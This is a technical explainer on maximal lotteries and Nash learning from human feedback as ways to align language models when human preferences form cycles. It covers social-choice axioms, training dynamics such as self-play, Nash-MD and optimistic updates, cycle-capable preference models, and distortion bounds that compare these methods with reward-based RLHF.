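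Composition-consistency prevents copies of C from changing the probabilities of A and B. In reward-based training, eight copies of C in the data make B the Borda winner. With a maximal lottery, A and B keep their probabilities of 1/9 and 2/9, and the copies share the remaining 2/3. If most people prefer one version of C to every other, that version gets the whole 2/3.

Cloning-consistency is a weaker requirement than composition-consistency: adding versions of one response must not affect the others. Random dictatorship, which picks an annotator at random and uses their favourite response, satisfies both cloning-consistency and population-consistency. Brandl and colleagues show that if a rule must also satisfy Condorcet-consistency, which requires that a Condorcet winner be an acceptable choice, only maximal lotteries again remain.

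| Rule | Population-consistency | Cloning-consistency | Condorcet-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Yes | No | No |
| Copeland's rule | No | No | Yes |
| Random dictatorship | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The choice between the last two rules depends on whether a Condorcet winner should always win. When everyone ranks D second and D beats each of the others, it seems right that D should win, but random dictatorship never chooses D because it is nobody's favourite. In a split of 51 to 49, this requirement is much harder to defend because it gives the minority nothing.

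Brandl and Brandt reach the same rule by starting from Arrow's theorem. They keep Arrow's Pareto and independence conditions but apply them to lotteries, and they don't require the group's preferences to be transitive. If annotators may rank the responses in any order and the rule treats everyone alike, the only remaining way to combine their preferences is to compare lotteries by expected margin.

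This way of escaping Arrow's theorem works only if each annotator prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better response, and such preferences can be cyclic even in one person. Suppose someone ranks nine responses, with 9 the best and 1 the worst. Lottery X gives 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, Y gives 1, 6 or 8, and Z gives 3, 5 or 7. X has a 5/9 chance of giving a better response than Y, Y has the same chance against Z, and so does Z against X. If annotators instead maximise expected utility, Brandl and Brandt find that treating everyone alike is compatible with Arrow's conditions only when each person simply divides the responses into good and bad.

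### After the draw

A maximal lottery is stable only until the model draws a response. Whichever response it draws, a majority of the hundred annotators prefer another one. On average, about 61 of them prefer one particular alternative to the response drawn, compared with 55 if the model always answers with C. A developer who mainly wants to keep that number low would do better with C.

But the replacement that complaining annotators want depends on which answer the lottery drew, and no single replacement policy wins more than half the comparisons with the lottery. For example, always giving B would please a majority when the lottery would have drawn C, but 80 of the hundred annotators would object when it would have drawn A.

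The same point bears on the money pump, a traditional argument against cyclic preferences. Someone who prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B might pay a little for each exchange and end up where they started, but with less money. Brandl and Brandt reply that if the person could choose any mixture of the three, they would choose the maximal one and refuse all later offers. This works only if they can commit to the mixture, because once they have drawn A, they will again want to exchange it for C. A developer can make this commitment by fixing the policy's probabilities in advance, although a user can undo it by asking for another answer.

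Even before the draw, the lottery is stable only if we average the margins. Suppose instead that the annotators voted between using the lottery and always answering with B, and each chose the policy more likely to give them the better response. The 20 people who like B best would vote for B, and so would the 35 who rank the responses A, B, C, because the lottery gives them a better response than B one time in nine and a worse one two times in three. B would win by 55 to 45.

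The expected margin is still zero because the 45 on the other side have more at stake. They rank B last, so for them the lottery is better than B seven times in nine and never worse. According to Brandl and colleagues, Richard Zeckhauser studied in 1969 the cycles that arise when people vote on lotteries, and the difficulty disappears if we replace ordinary majority rule with expected majority rule. Expected majority rule is a reasonable way to compare policies, but a population can still vote by ordinary majority to abandon a lottery that is stable under it.

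Whether people accept a lottery also depends on what they use it for. Brandl and colleagues concede that choosing a president this way would be highly controversial, but think it could suit coworkers who decide every day where to have lunch. Over many repetitions, people receive close to the average outcome, so risk aversion matters less. A language model answers similar prompts many times, which favours a lottery, but a user who asks once about a serious illness gets only one draw.

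People can also manipulate the lottery by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 40 of a hundred people rank the responses A, B, C; 15 rank them B, C, A; and 45 rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 85 to 15, and the maximal lottery gives A, B and C with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%. If five of the 40 pretend to prefer B to A, A's majority over B falls to 80 to 20 and the probabilities become about 11%, 22% and 67%. The five have made their favourite response, A, more likely and their least favourite, C, less likely by ranking A below B.

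The reason is that the lottery chooses C less often when A beats B by a smaller margin. Allan Gibbard's work in the 1970s implies that random dictatorship is the only rule that avoids all such manipulation without ever choosing a response that everyone considers worse than another. Maximal lotteries are safe from it when there is a Condorcet winner. Paid annotators may have little reason to attempt manipulation, but users who know that their feedback will shape the model might try it.

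### Small changes that move the lottery

A maximal lottery can change suddenly when the population changes slightly. In the running example, suppose four of the 35 people who rank the responses A, B, C swap B and C. B now beats C by only 51 to 49, and the lottery gives A, B and C with probabilities of about 2%, 24% and 73%. If two more people do the same, C beats B by 51 to 49 and becomes the Condorcet winner, so the lottery always gives C and B's probability drops from 24% to zero.

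Near-duplicates can cause similar jumps. The axioms ensure that adding an exact copy of one response doesn't change the probabilities of the others, but Halpern and colleagues point out that adding an almost identical response can change them, however similar it is. Suppose that 501 of 1,001 people prefer B to A, so the lottery always gives B. We then add A′, which differs from A by one word. Most people think A′ is slightly better than A, and one of the 501 likes the change enough to prefer A′ to B. A′ now beats both A and B, so B's probability falls from 100% to zero.

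This requires A and B to be nearly tied, so the population as a whole loses little by the switch. Without such a near-tie, adding a near-duplicate has less effect. Suppose we add C′ to the running example, and 61 people prefer it to A, 45 prefer it to B and 51 prefer it to C. C′ replaces C entirely, but A's probability stays at about 11% and B's rises only from 22% to 24%. The model's answers therefore change in wording but hardly in substance.

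### Allowing for an uncertain population

Sudden changes are more serious when they involve distinct groups. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, consider two groups of people who compare three language models. Suppose that every majority is two to one. English speakers prefer Model 1 to both others, and Model 2 to Model 3. Spanish speakers prefer Model 1 to Model 2, Model 2 to Model 3, and Model 3 to Model 1. (Khalaf and colleagues use majorities of 80 to 20, which consistent people can't produce in a circle, but the maximal lotteries are the same.)

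If English speakers make up 49% of the population, the maximal lottery uses Models 1 and 3 about half the time each, and Model 2 about 1% of the time. At 51%, it always uses Model 1. Spanish speakers then get a model that loses to Model 3 by two to one. A developer who doesn't know the exact mix of future users can't rely on either lottery.

Khalaf and colleagues therefore define a robust lottery, which maximises the worst expected margin over a whole range of plausible populations:

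max over p of [ min over M in 𝓜 of ( min over q of M(p, q) ) ]

Here 𝓜 is the set of margins that different mixes of the groups would produce. A number ρ between 0 and 1 sets how far the mix can differ from the one in the data. The robust lottery is the ordinary maximal lottery when ρ = 0. When ρ = 1, any mix is possible, so the robust lottery is the one that does best in the worst-off group.

In the example with ρ = 1, the robust lottery uses Model 1 two thirds of the time and Model 2 one third of the time. It wins at least 44% of the time against any rival in both groups, whereas always using Model 1 could win as little as 33% of the time among Spanish speakers. The lottery includes Model 2, even though both groups prefer Model 1, and leaves out Model 3. Model 2 is included because Spanish speakers prefer it to Model 3, the rival that beats Model 1.

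The robust version no longer guarantees an even contest, because there may be no lottery that holds every rival to 50% in every group. It also no longer satisfies population-consistency when there are three or more alternatives. It still satisfies a version of Condorcet-consistency for an alternative that never loses under any plausible mix. Adding copies of an alternative, or inferior versions of it, doesn't change the probabilities of the others. A linear program can still find the lottery when the uncertainty is about the sizes of the groups.

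Khalaf and colleagues also show how to choose ρ when the group sizes come from a sample. With four groups and 10,000 observations, their formula allows about 5% of the population to move between groups. With 95% confidence, the resulting lottery has a win rate of at least about 41% against any rival in the true population. This guarantee is modest, and it assumes each group's margins are known exactly.

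A test of the method used votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models. The alternatives were whole models, mostly from 2025, and the votes were grouped by the language of the prompt. The ordinary maximal lottery chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro every time. With ρ = 1, the robust lottery divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

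On votes held back for testing, larger values of ρ raised the win rate in the worst-off group and slightly lowered it in the best-off groups. The same happened on the HUMAINE dataset, with people grouped by ethnicity. On LMArena, the gap between win rates on the original votes and on the held-back votes also fell, from about 6% to about 2%, so the robust lottery depended less on which votes happened to be in the sample.

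In the pooled LMArena votes, the ordinary maximal lottery always chooses Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barring ties, this implies that Gemini won a majority against every other model, so the result isn't evidence of a cycle. The robust lottery mixed four models because speakers of different languages disagreed. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two different language groups drawn at random in proportion to their sizes would have opposite majorities 42% to 47% of the time.

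## Can training reach that mixture?

In theory, training can reach that mixture. If a model competes against itself and training shifts probability towards winning responses, the average of its policies over many rounds approaches the maximal lottery. With some changes to the method, its latest policy does too. Experiments have confirmed this for choices among three abstract options. For language models, the closest test used a population whose equilibrium gives every response the same probability, which is an easy target.

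### Learning from wins instead of scores

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed training a policy towards the equilibrium of the game between two lotteries. Nash learning from human feedback, or NLHF, has four steps:

1. Train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates P(y ≻ z). Developers can start from a language model that they ask which of two answers is better, then train it further on people's choices.
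2. Draw one response from the policy in training and another from a rival policy, which may be an earlier version of the model or the model itself.
3. Use the preference model to estimate the chance that an annotator prefers the first response.
4. Make that response more likely if the chance is above one half and less likely if it is below, usually with a KL penalty.

A reward model may rank A and C differently depending on how often B appears in the data. A preference model avoids this problem in principle, because 40% of people prefer A to C however often that pair appears. With limited data, its estimates will still be less accurate for rare pairs.

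*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that without a KL penalty, the equilibrium of this game is exactly the maximal lottery. People who like two responses equally count as half a vote for each. Ordinary comparison data give the same result if these people choose between the two at random.

### Why the simplest update goes round in circles

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed self-play preference optimisation (SPO), in which the policy is its own rival. For one prompt, the update is

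π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))

Here P(y ≻ π_t) is the chance that an annotator prefers y to a response drawn from the current policy, and η is the step size. In practice, the developer samples several responses, compares them, and uses each response's share of wins as its reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning step. Earlier methods trained two competing models, but one is enough because two copies that start identical and follow the same rule in a symmetric game stay identical.

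Suppose a policy for the hundred annotators starts by giving A, B and C equally often. A wins 57% of its comparisons with this policy, B wins 42% and C wins 52%. With η = 1, the next policy gives A 35.6% of the time, B 30.6% and C 33.8%.

As B becomes rarer, A gets fewer easy wins, and C overtakes it. Once C dominates and A is rare, B starts to win because it beats C. As B becomes more common, A succeeds again. If the steps are very small, the policy repeats the same loop forever.

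| Point on the loop | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A at its highest | 43% | 14% | 42% |
| C at its highest | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| A at its lowest | 0.5% | 25% | 75% |
| B at its highest | 6% | 57% | 37% |
| Average over one lap | 11% | 22% | 67% |

To see why the policy never gets closer to the maximal lottery p*, we can follow the distance KL(p* ‖ π_t). Each update changes it by

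log Σ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) − η Σ p*(y) P(y ≻ π_t)

The second sum is the maximal lottery's win rate against the current policy. In this example it is always one half, so the second term is η/2. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the first term is at least η times the policy's win rate against itself. That win rate is also one half, and the distance therefore never falls. With tiny steps the distance stays almost constant, and with larger steps the policy spirals outwards.

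### The average settles even though the policy doesn't

The last row of the table must be the maximal lottery. Every response ends a full lap with the same probability it started with, so its gains and losses cancelled and its win rate averaged 50% over the lap. Each response therefore wins exactly half its comparisons with the average policy, and only the maximal lottery has that property here.

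Swamy and colleagues prove a more general result, which needs no neat loop. Many learning rules have low regret, meaning that over many rounds they do nearly as well as the best fixed response would have done. Since a policy always wins exactly half its comparisons with itself, no fixed response can have done much better than half either. If π̄ is the average policy over T rounds, then for every response y,

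P(y ≻ π̄) ≤ 1/2 + Regret(T)/T

For the update above, with a well-chosen step size, the last term is at most √(log n / 2T), where n is the number of responses. With three responses, about 5,500 rounds guarantee that no rival wins more than 51% of its comparisons with the average policy. With a million responses, about 69,000 rounds are enough, so the number of rounds needed grows slowly with the number of responses. This calculation assumes that every response's win rate is known exactly during training.

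Swamy and colleagues show that when one response clearly beats all the others, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T. A method designed for cycles therefore needn't slow training much when there is no cycle.

The average is awkward to use with a large language model. A developer could save the model after each round and pick a saved copy at random for each prompt, but storing thousands of copies takes a lot of storage. Averaging the copies' parameters into one model takes less, but that model's probabilities generally aren't the average of the copies' probabilities. It would be more convenient if the latest policy itself converged, which is called last-iterate convergence.

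### How a KL penalty stops the circling

Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player, so the first player's payoff against π′ becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

This game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty makes the payoff strictly concave in the first player's policy and strictly convex in the second's. Each policy therefore has only one best reply. If a symmetric zero-sum game had two equilibrium policies, each would be a best reply to both itself and the other, which strict concavity rules out.

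At the equilibrium,

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π) / τ)

This resembles the formula for reward-based training, with the win rate in place of the reward. But a response's win rate depends on how often the policy gives the other responses, while a reward stays fixed as the policy changes. So for the hundred annotators, the equilibrium approaches the maximal lottery as τ shrinks instead of collapsing to A. The figures below assume a reference model that gives the three responses equally often.

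| Penalty weight τ | A | B | C | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 31% | 34% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 16% | 48% | 53% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 19% | 67% | 50.5% |
| No penalty | 11% | 22% | 67% | 50% |

With τ = 0.1, the policy is almost unbeatable, since no rival wins against it more than 53% of the time. But its proportions are still wrong, because it gives A more than three times as often as the maximal lottery does.

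To reach the penalised equilibrium, Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm called Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, the family of updates to which it belongs. Each round first blends the current policy with the reference model:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ)

The policy then competes against this blend, not against itself:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ m_t))

If π* is the penalised equilibrium, the distance to it satisfies

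KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η²

The blending shrinks the distance by a fixed proportion in each round, and the term 2η² accounts for overshooting. Reducing the step size over time makes the overshoot shrink faster than the effect of the blending. With η = 2/(τ(t + 2)) in round t, the distance after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

A smaller τ brings the equilibrium closer to the maximal lottery but makes this guarantee much weaker. Getting the distance to the equilibrium below 0.01 could take up to 80,000 rounds with τ = 0.1 and up to eight million with τ = 0.01, though training may converge much sooner.

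A similar method keeps the pull towards the reference model but lets the policy compete against itself. Its latest policy also converges, but Munos and colleagues point out that its guaranteed speed depends on the smallest probability the reference model assigns to any response. This is a serious weakness for language models, which assign a tiny probability to any particular page of text. The guarantee for Nash-MD doesn't depend on this smallest probability.

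### Settling without a penalty

The latest policy can also converge without a penalty if each update anticipates the next one. An optimistic update assumes that win rates will change in the next round by as much as they did in the last:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η [2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1})])

On a circular path, this correction bends each step inwards. For the hundred annotators, with η = 1 and a policy already near the maximal lottery, one lap takes about 109 rounds. Over each lap, the plain update moves the policy about 20% further from the lottery, while the optimistic update moves it about 17% closer.

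Extragradient methods do something similar. They take a trial step, measure win rates there, and then take the real step from the original position. *Extragradient Preference Optimization* (Zhou et al., 2025) applies this idea to NLHF.

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) proves that training can reach the equilibrium of the original game at a linear rate. After an initial period, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, even if the equilibrium isn't unique. This improves on Nash-MD because the target is the maximal lottery itself and the error shrinks geometrically instead of in proportion to 1/T.

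Newer methods don't always have stronger guarantees. Direct Nash optimisation, which Rosset and colleagues introduced in 2024, provably converges only on average, according to *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026). The same is true of a 2026 method by Huang and colleagues, which the next part describes.

The proofs also assume that training can set each response's probability freely. A real model adjusts shared parameters using win rates from a few samples, and a response that isn't sampled can't win. When A is at its lowest point on the loop, ten samples will contain no A about 95% of the time, even though training should promote A soon afterwards. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how standard online training compares only responses sampled from the current policy, and studies ways to explore more widely.

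### Preference models that can represent a cycle

All these methods need a preference model that can represent a cycle. The most direct design takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that one is preferred to the other. These preferences need not be transitive, but comparing every pair of K responses takes roughly K² runs of the model.

The General Preference Model, by Zhang and colleagues, needs only one run per response. It represents each response by a list of numbers, or vector, v(y) and computes

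s(y, z) = v(y)ᵀ W v(z)

where W is a fixed skew-symmetric matrix, so that s(z, y) = −s(y, z). The predicted probability that people prefer y is σ(s(y, z)), where σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. With two numbers per response, the simplest version is

s(y, z) = v₁(y)v₂(z) − v₂(y)v₁(z)

Two numbers each for A, B and C are enough to represent the hundred annotators' preferences. If A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1.39) and C is (−0.14, −0.41), the formula predicts that 80% prefer A to B, 55% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A.

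With two numbers per response, this design can't represent a population that has both a cycle and a clear winner, such as one where A, B and C form a cycle and response D, the survey of views, beats all three. We can draw each response's two numbers as an arrow from the centre of a page, and a response beats those whose arrows lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. To beat A, B and C, D would need all three of their arrows within one half-turn. But three responses can form a cycle only if their arrows surround the centre, and then no half-turn contains them all.

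Longer vectors help, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for any fixed length, some cycle leaves no room for a response that beats all its members. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) therefore adds an ordinary reward:

s(y, z) = r(y) − r(z) + v(y)ᵀ W v(z)

The rewards represent the transitive part of people's preferences, and the vectors represent the cyclic part. D can beat everything in a cycle if its reward is high enough.

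To calculate this split for the hundred annotators, we convert each result to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of votes for to votes against. The cyclic part is the average log-odds around the circle, and differences in reward account for the rest.

| Comparison | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.386 | 0.722 | 0.664 |
| B over C | 0.201 | −0.463 | 0.664 |
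| C over A | 0.405 | −0.259 | 0.664 |

The transitive part ranks the responses A, C, B, as the Borda count does. On its own, the cyclic part would make each response beat the next by about 66 to 34.

Huang and colleagues tested HRC on artificial preferences over four responses, in which three formed a cycle and the fourth beat them all. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognise the best response, which appears in half of the six pairs, and then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. HRC finished the first stage sooner than a General Preference Model with four numbers per response, and ended with higher accuracy. A General Preference Model with two numbers per response failed to learn the cycle.

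This shows that HRC can learn a cycle, but its results on ordinary data don't show that learning cycles was necessary. On RewardBench 2, where a model must find the best of four responses, HRC scored 57.6% with a small Gemma model, compared with 55.9% for a Bradley–Terry reward model and 56.4% for the better General Preference Model. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, HRC scored 71.0% and the other two both scored 70.1%.

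These gains are small, and a test with a correct best answer doesn't require a model to represent cycles. Removing individual components from HRC sometimes raised its Llama score by up to 0.6 points, close to its lead of 0.85. The vectors also failed to isolate the cyclic part, which requires them to average zero. In the Gemma model, one of their two components averaged −0.51. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors may have captured some of the transitive part.

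### Tests with a known cycle

Swamy and colleagues ran the clearest test of equilibrium proportions. They combined three groups, each with consistent preferences over three options, so that the majorities formed a cycle. They varied the sizes of the groups and compared the results with the exact equilibrium. SPO matched it almost perfectly, while training with a reward model typically chose a single option. The difference must come from the cycle, because a single reward can't represent one. But the options were abstract actions, and the study didn't train any language models.

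In the same paper's example of circling, a simulated four-legged robot moved around a plane, and the preferences depended only on where it finished. A run lost to any run that finished up to an eighth of a turn further round the centre, and within each sector, finishing further out was better. By symmetry, the equilibrium should spread its finishing points evenly around the centre. During training, the robot's finishing points swept out full circles, so the average over training was about right, but each policy seems to have favoured one direction. The practical version of SPO keeps only the policy that performs best on validation data, so it would discard the average that the theorem is about.

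SPO often learned at least as fast as the reward-based method, even when the preferences came from a single hidden reward and so contained no cycles. A faster or better result from self-play is therefore not evidence that the preferences were intransitive. With some preferences flipped at random, the reward-based method did better in some tasks, presumably because fitting a reward averages out noise.

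In principle, ordinary RLHF could work similarly to SPO if it were repeated often enough. A response's Borda score against the policy's own responses is its win rate against that policy, which is what SPO rewards. Swamy and colleagues therefore suggest that frequent retraining on fresh comparisons might reach the equilibrium on average. But their reward-based method retrained its reward model continuously and still converged to a single option in the three-option test. This may be because it trained on stored older behaviour as well as fresh samples.

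*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tests the question more directly by training a language model, Gemma 2 2B, to name its favourite colour. Each dataset contained 2,048 comparisons by simulated people. In one population, two fifths of people ranked the colours red, green, blue, and three fifths ranked them blue, red, green. Reward-based training produced a model that nearly always answered red, while SPO produced one that nearly always answered blue, the Condorcet winner. When green was not an option, both models answered blue.

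That result shows an advantage over the Borda count, but these preferences contain no cycle. Another population did have a cycle, because it was split equally among three rankings: red, green, blue; green, blue, red; and blue, red, green. SPO gave each colour about 33% of the time, which matches the maximal lottery. In a run without a KL penalty, reward-based training gave green every time.

Unfortunately, the set-up also encouraged equal probabilities. The researchers used a bonus for varied answers and made 10% of each training batch a uniform sample of the three colours. Either could have pushed the model towards equal shares whatever the majorities were. SPO also received the exact share of simulated people who preferred each colour, so the experiment didn't test whether it could learn those shares through a preference model. The experiment does show that a language model can keep giving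 several answers when the majorities form a cycle, but it is weak evidence that the model would find the right proportions if they were unequal.

### Tests on ordinary language tasks

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then had a larger model, PaLM 2, compare the summaries. Training against a blend of the current and original models, as Nash-MD does, evidently helped. The best version of Nash-MD beat the reward-based model 60% of the time, while pure self-play beat it 49% of the time and a policy trained solely to beat the original model did so 15% of the time.

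Munos and colleagues don't claim that this proves NLHF better than RLHF. NLHF learned from a preference model and RLHF from a reward model, and the preference model agreed with human ratings more often, so NLHF may have done better just because its training signal was more accurate.

The results contain a cycle among the trained models. A model that averaged past policies beat the reward-based model, the reward-based model beat self-play, and self-play beat the averaged model. But each won only about 51% of the time, which could be chance, and the best Nash-MD model beat all 13 others. The main experiment didn't test whether the preferences over summaries were intransitive, or measure how often the trained model gave each kind of summary.

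Later studies mostly report win rates on public benchmarks. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the practical version of direct Nash optimisation reached a 33% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, after adjusting for length. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the training comparisons and supplied some of the example answers, so the model may have improved largely by learning from a stronger one.

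Huang and colleagues used HRC to train a language model by dynamic self-play preference optimisation, which emphasises the transitive part of the preferences at first and gradually restores the cyclic part. In round t, it multiplies the transitive part by 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − λ/√t. With Gemma as the preference model, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 peaked at 44.75%, compared with 43% for training on the full preferences throughout. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, it reached 46.8%, compared with 40.9% for training with a Bradley–Terry reward.

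The schedule makes it hard to attribute these gains to cycles. The main comparison comes from the third round, with λ = 1. If the first round is t = 1, the cyclic part had no weight in that round and only 42% of its full weight by the third, when the transitive part still had 158%. On AlpacaEval, giving the cyclic part less weight than it has in the full preferences improved the result.

There is a more basic reason these benchmarks can't show whether a model has reached the equilibrium. They measure its win rate against a fixed rival, and a model can maximize that rate by always giving the same response. If the rival always gives A to the hundred annotators, a model that always gives C wins 60% of the time. The maximal lottery wins only 50%, so it would look worse.

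The duality gap is a better measure, and *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* uses it to track how far a policy is from equilibrium. Without a KL penalty, the gap equals the best possible rival's expected margin over the policy, so it is zero for a maximal lottery and 0.20 for a policy that always answers with A. Calculating the gap requires finding that rival, which is easy with three responses but difficult with every possible text.

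None of these experiments trained a language model on a cycle with unequal equilibrium probabilities and then counted its answers. The hundred annotators' preferences would be suitable for such a test. Researchers could start from a model that strongly favours A, leave out any bonus for variety, and see whether it learns to give A 11% of the time, B 22% and C 67%. A thousand answers would be enough to estimate C's share to within about three percentage points.

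## How much average satisfaction does a single policy give up?

Majority comparisons count mild and strong preferences equally, so a policy that does well in them can have low average utility. How low depends on how sharply people's choices respond to differences in quality. If people would choose a perfect response over a worthless one 99% of the time, training towards the maximal lottery achieves at least 43% of the best average utility any single lottery could achieve. No method that uses only one comparison per person can guarantee more.

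### The same comparisons from different populations

When two responses are almost equally good, people choose between them almost at random, so how often they choose each one might show how strong their preferences are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study a model that allows for this. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses y over z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))). This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, but with separate utilities for each person instead of one set of scores for everybody.

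If developers could ask one person the same question many times, the frequencies would reveal the gap in that person's utilities. Usually they get one answer per person, and pooling these answers hides the gaps. With β = 5, for example, two very different populations can both choose B over C 55% of the time:

- In a mild population, everyone values B at 0.54 and C at 0.50, so each person chooses B 55% of the time.
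- In a divided population, 75% of people value B at 0.2 and C at 0, and they choose B 73% of the time. The other 25% value C at 1 and B at 0, and they almost never choose B. Overall, B again gets 55%.

The mild population is slightly better off with B, while the divided population is much better off with C (an average utility of 0.25, compared with 0.15 for B). A developer could not use single comparisons to tell which population had answered, however many they collected.

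Always answering with C gives up little average utility in the mild population, but it could give up much more in another. B would also get 55% if 15% of people valued B at 1 and C at 0, while everyone else valued C at 0.023 and B at 0. B's average utility would then be 0.15, and C's only 0.02.

### A guarantee for the maximal lottery

The distortion of a method is the largest value, over all possible populations, of the ratio

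(best average utility of any single lottery) / (average utility of the method's lottery)

when the method has unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that the method might deliver only half of what was possible.

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion to voting theory in 2006. In the classic version, voters rank the options without error, and the Borda count has infinite distortion. Even the best randomized rule has a distortion that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, which would make the guarantee useless for a language model with endless possible responses. Gölz and colleagues show that when voters' choices are noisy, this dependence on the number of responses disappears.

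Their proof for Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains towards the maximal lottery, is short. Someone who values y at u and z at v adds f(u − v) to the margin of y over z, where f(d) = 2σ(βd) − 1. As d rises from 0 to 1, f rises steeply at first and then flattens. Its graph therefore lies below the tangent at zero, which has slope β/2, and above the straight line from f(0) to f(1), which has slope

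s = (e^β − 1)/(e^β + 1)

Together, the two lines give

f(u − v) ≤ (β/2)u − sv

If u is at least v, the tangent gives f(u − v) ≤ (β/2)(u − v), and replacing β/2 with the smaller number s in front of v does not lower the right side. If u is less than v, the straight line gives f(u − v) ≤ su − sv, and replacing s with β/2 in front of u does not lower the right side. In both cases, f(u − v) ≤ (β/2)u − sv.

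The right side is linear in the two utilities, so we can average it over all people and over the responses that two lotteries draw. If U(p) is the average utility of lottery p, then

M(p, q) ≤ (β/2)U(p) − sU(q)

A maximal lottery p has a margin of at least zero against every other lottery, including the lottery q* with the highest average utility. So 0 ≤ (β/2)U(p) − sU(q*), and therefore

U(q*)/U(p) ≤ (β/2)(e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1)

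The developer doesn't need to know which lottery is q*, because the maximal lottery doesn't lose on average to any other lottery, including q*.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion at most | Guaranteed share of the best average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 43% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

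Gölz and colleagues use the 99% figure to illustrate a plausible value of β, and they consider 2.34 quite reasonable for a worst case. The 99% is an assumption, not a measurement of how people judge language models.

### Why decisive people make the worst case worse

The bound is the ratio of the two slopes, so it measures how far the choice curve is from a straight line. With β = 1, the curve is nearly straight. A person who values y 0.3 above z chooses y 57% of the time, and someone who values y 1 above z chooses it 73% of the time. The second person's preference is about three times as strong as the first's, and it counts about three times as much, measured by how far each percentage is from 50%.

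With β = 10, these figures become 95% and almost 100%, so the two people are practically indistinguishable. As β grows without limit, each choice shows only which response a person prefers, and the guarantee no longer holds.

People who choose erratically aren't better annotators in practice, because a developer needs more comparisons when the answers are noisy. The guarantee assumes unlimited comparisons. With limited data, the sampling error grows in proportion to 1/β.

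### No method can guarantee more from one comparison each

No method can improve on this bound if each person makes only one comparison. To see why, imagine 1,000 responses, one of which is special. One fifth of the population values the special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining four fifths value it at 0 and each of the others at 0.1.

With β = 5, the special response's supporters almost always choose it, while each other person chooses against it 62% of the time, so overall it wins about 50% of its comparisons. Every other pair of responses also splits evenly. The data therefore look like coin tosses whichever response is special, and a method can only guess which one it is.

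The special response has an average utility of 0.2, while every other response has 0.08. A method that guesses among 1,000 responses will almost certainly get 0.08, which makes the ratio 2.5. Shrinking the 0.1 and the size of the minority together raises the ratio to the 2.53 in the table. Gölz and colleagues prove that the match is exact for every β as the number of responses grows, so NLHF has the lowest possible distortion.

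Asking each person for more comparisons doesn't automatically help. The same lower bound applies to any method that rarely chooses a response that loses to every other response, including NLHF and ordinary RLHF. These two methods use the share of people who prefer each response, but ignore which answers came from the same person.

### Reward-based training

Without a KL penalty, RLHF chooses the Borda winner, and its distortion is higher than NLHF's for every β. The exact distortion of RLHF is unknown, but by the formulas of Gölz and colleagues it is between about 3.5 and 6.4 for β = 5, and between 8 and 25 for β = 10. The upper limits are the squares of the NLHF bounds because the proof uses the inequality twice. RLHF does badly when nearly all comparisons are against the same response. A response that narrowly beats that one can then win, even if people value a third response far more.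 Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion.

A KL penalty makes the difference between NLHF and RLHF much larger. The fair comparison is then with the best policy that stays equally close to the reference model. NLHF keeps the same guarantee, because its policy doesn't lose on average to any policy within that distance. RLHF can do exponentially worse as β grows.

For example, let β = 5 and suppose that 97 of 100 people value response X at 0.2, Y at 0 and Z at 1. The other three value Y at 1 and the rest at 0. The 97 would be happiest with Z, but the reference model hardly ever gives Z, and the penalty for changing that outweighs the gain. In practice, the choice is between X, with an average utility of 0.194, and Y, with 0.03.

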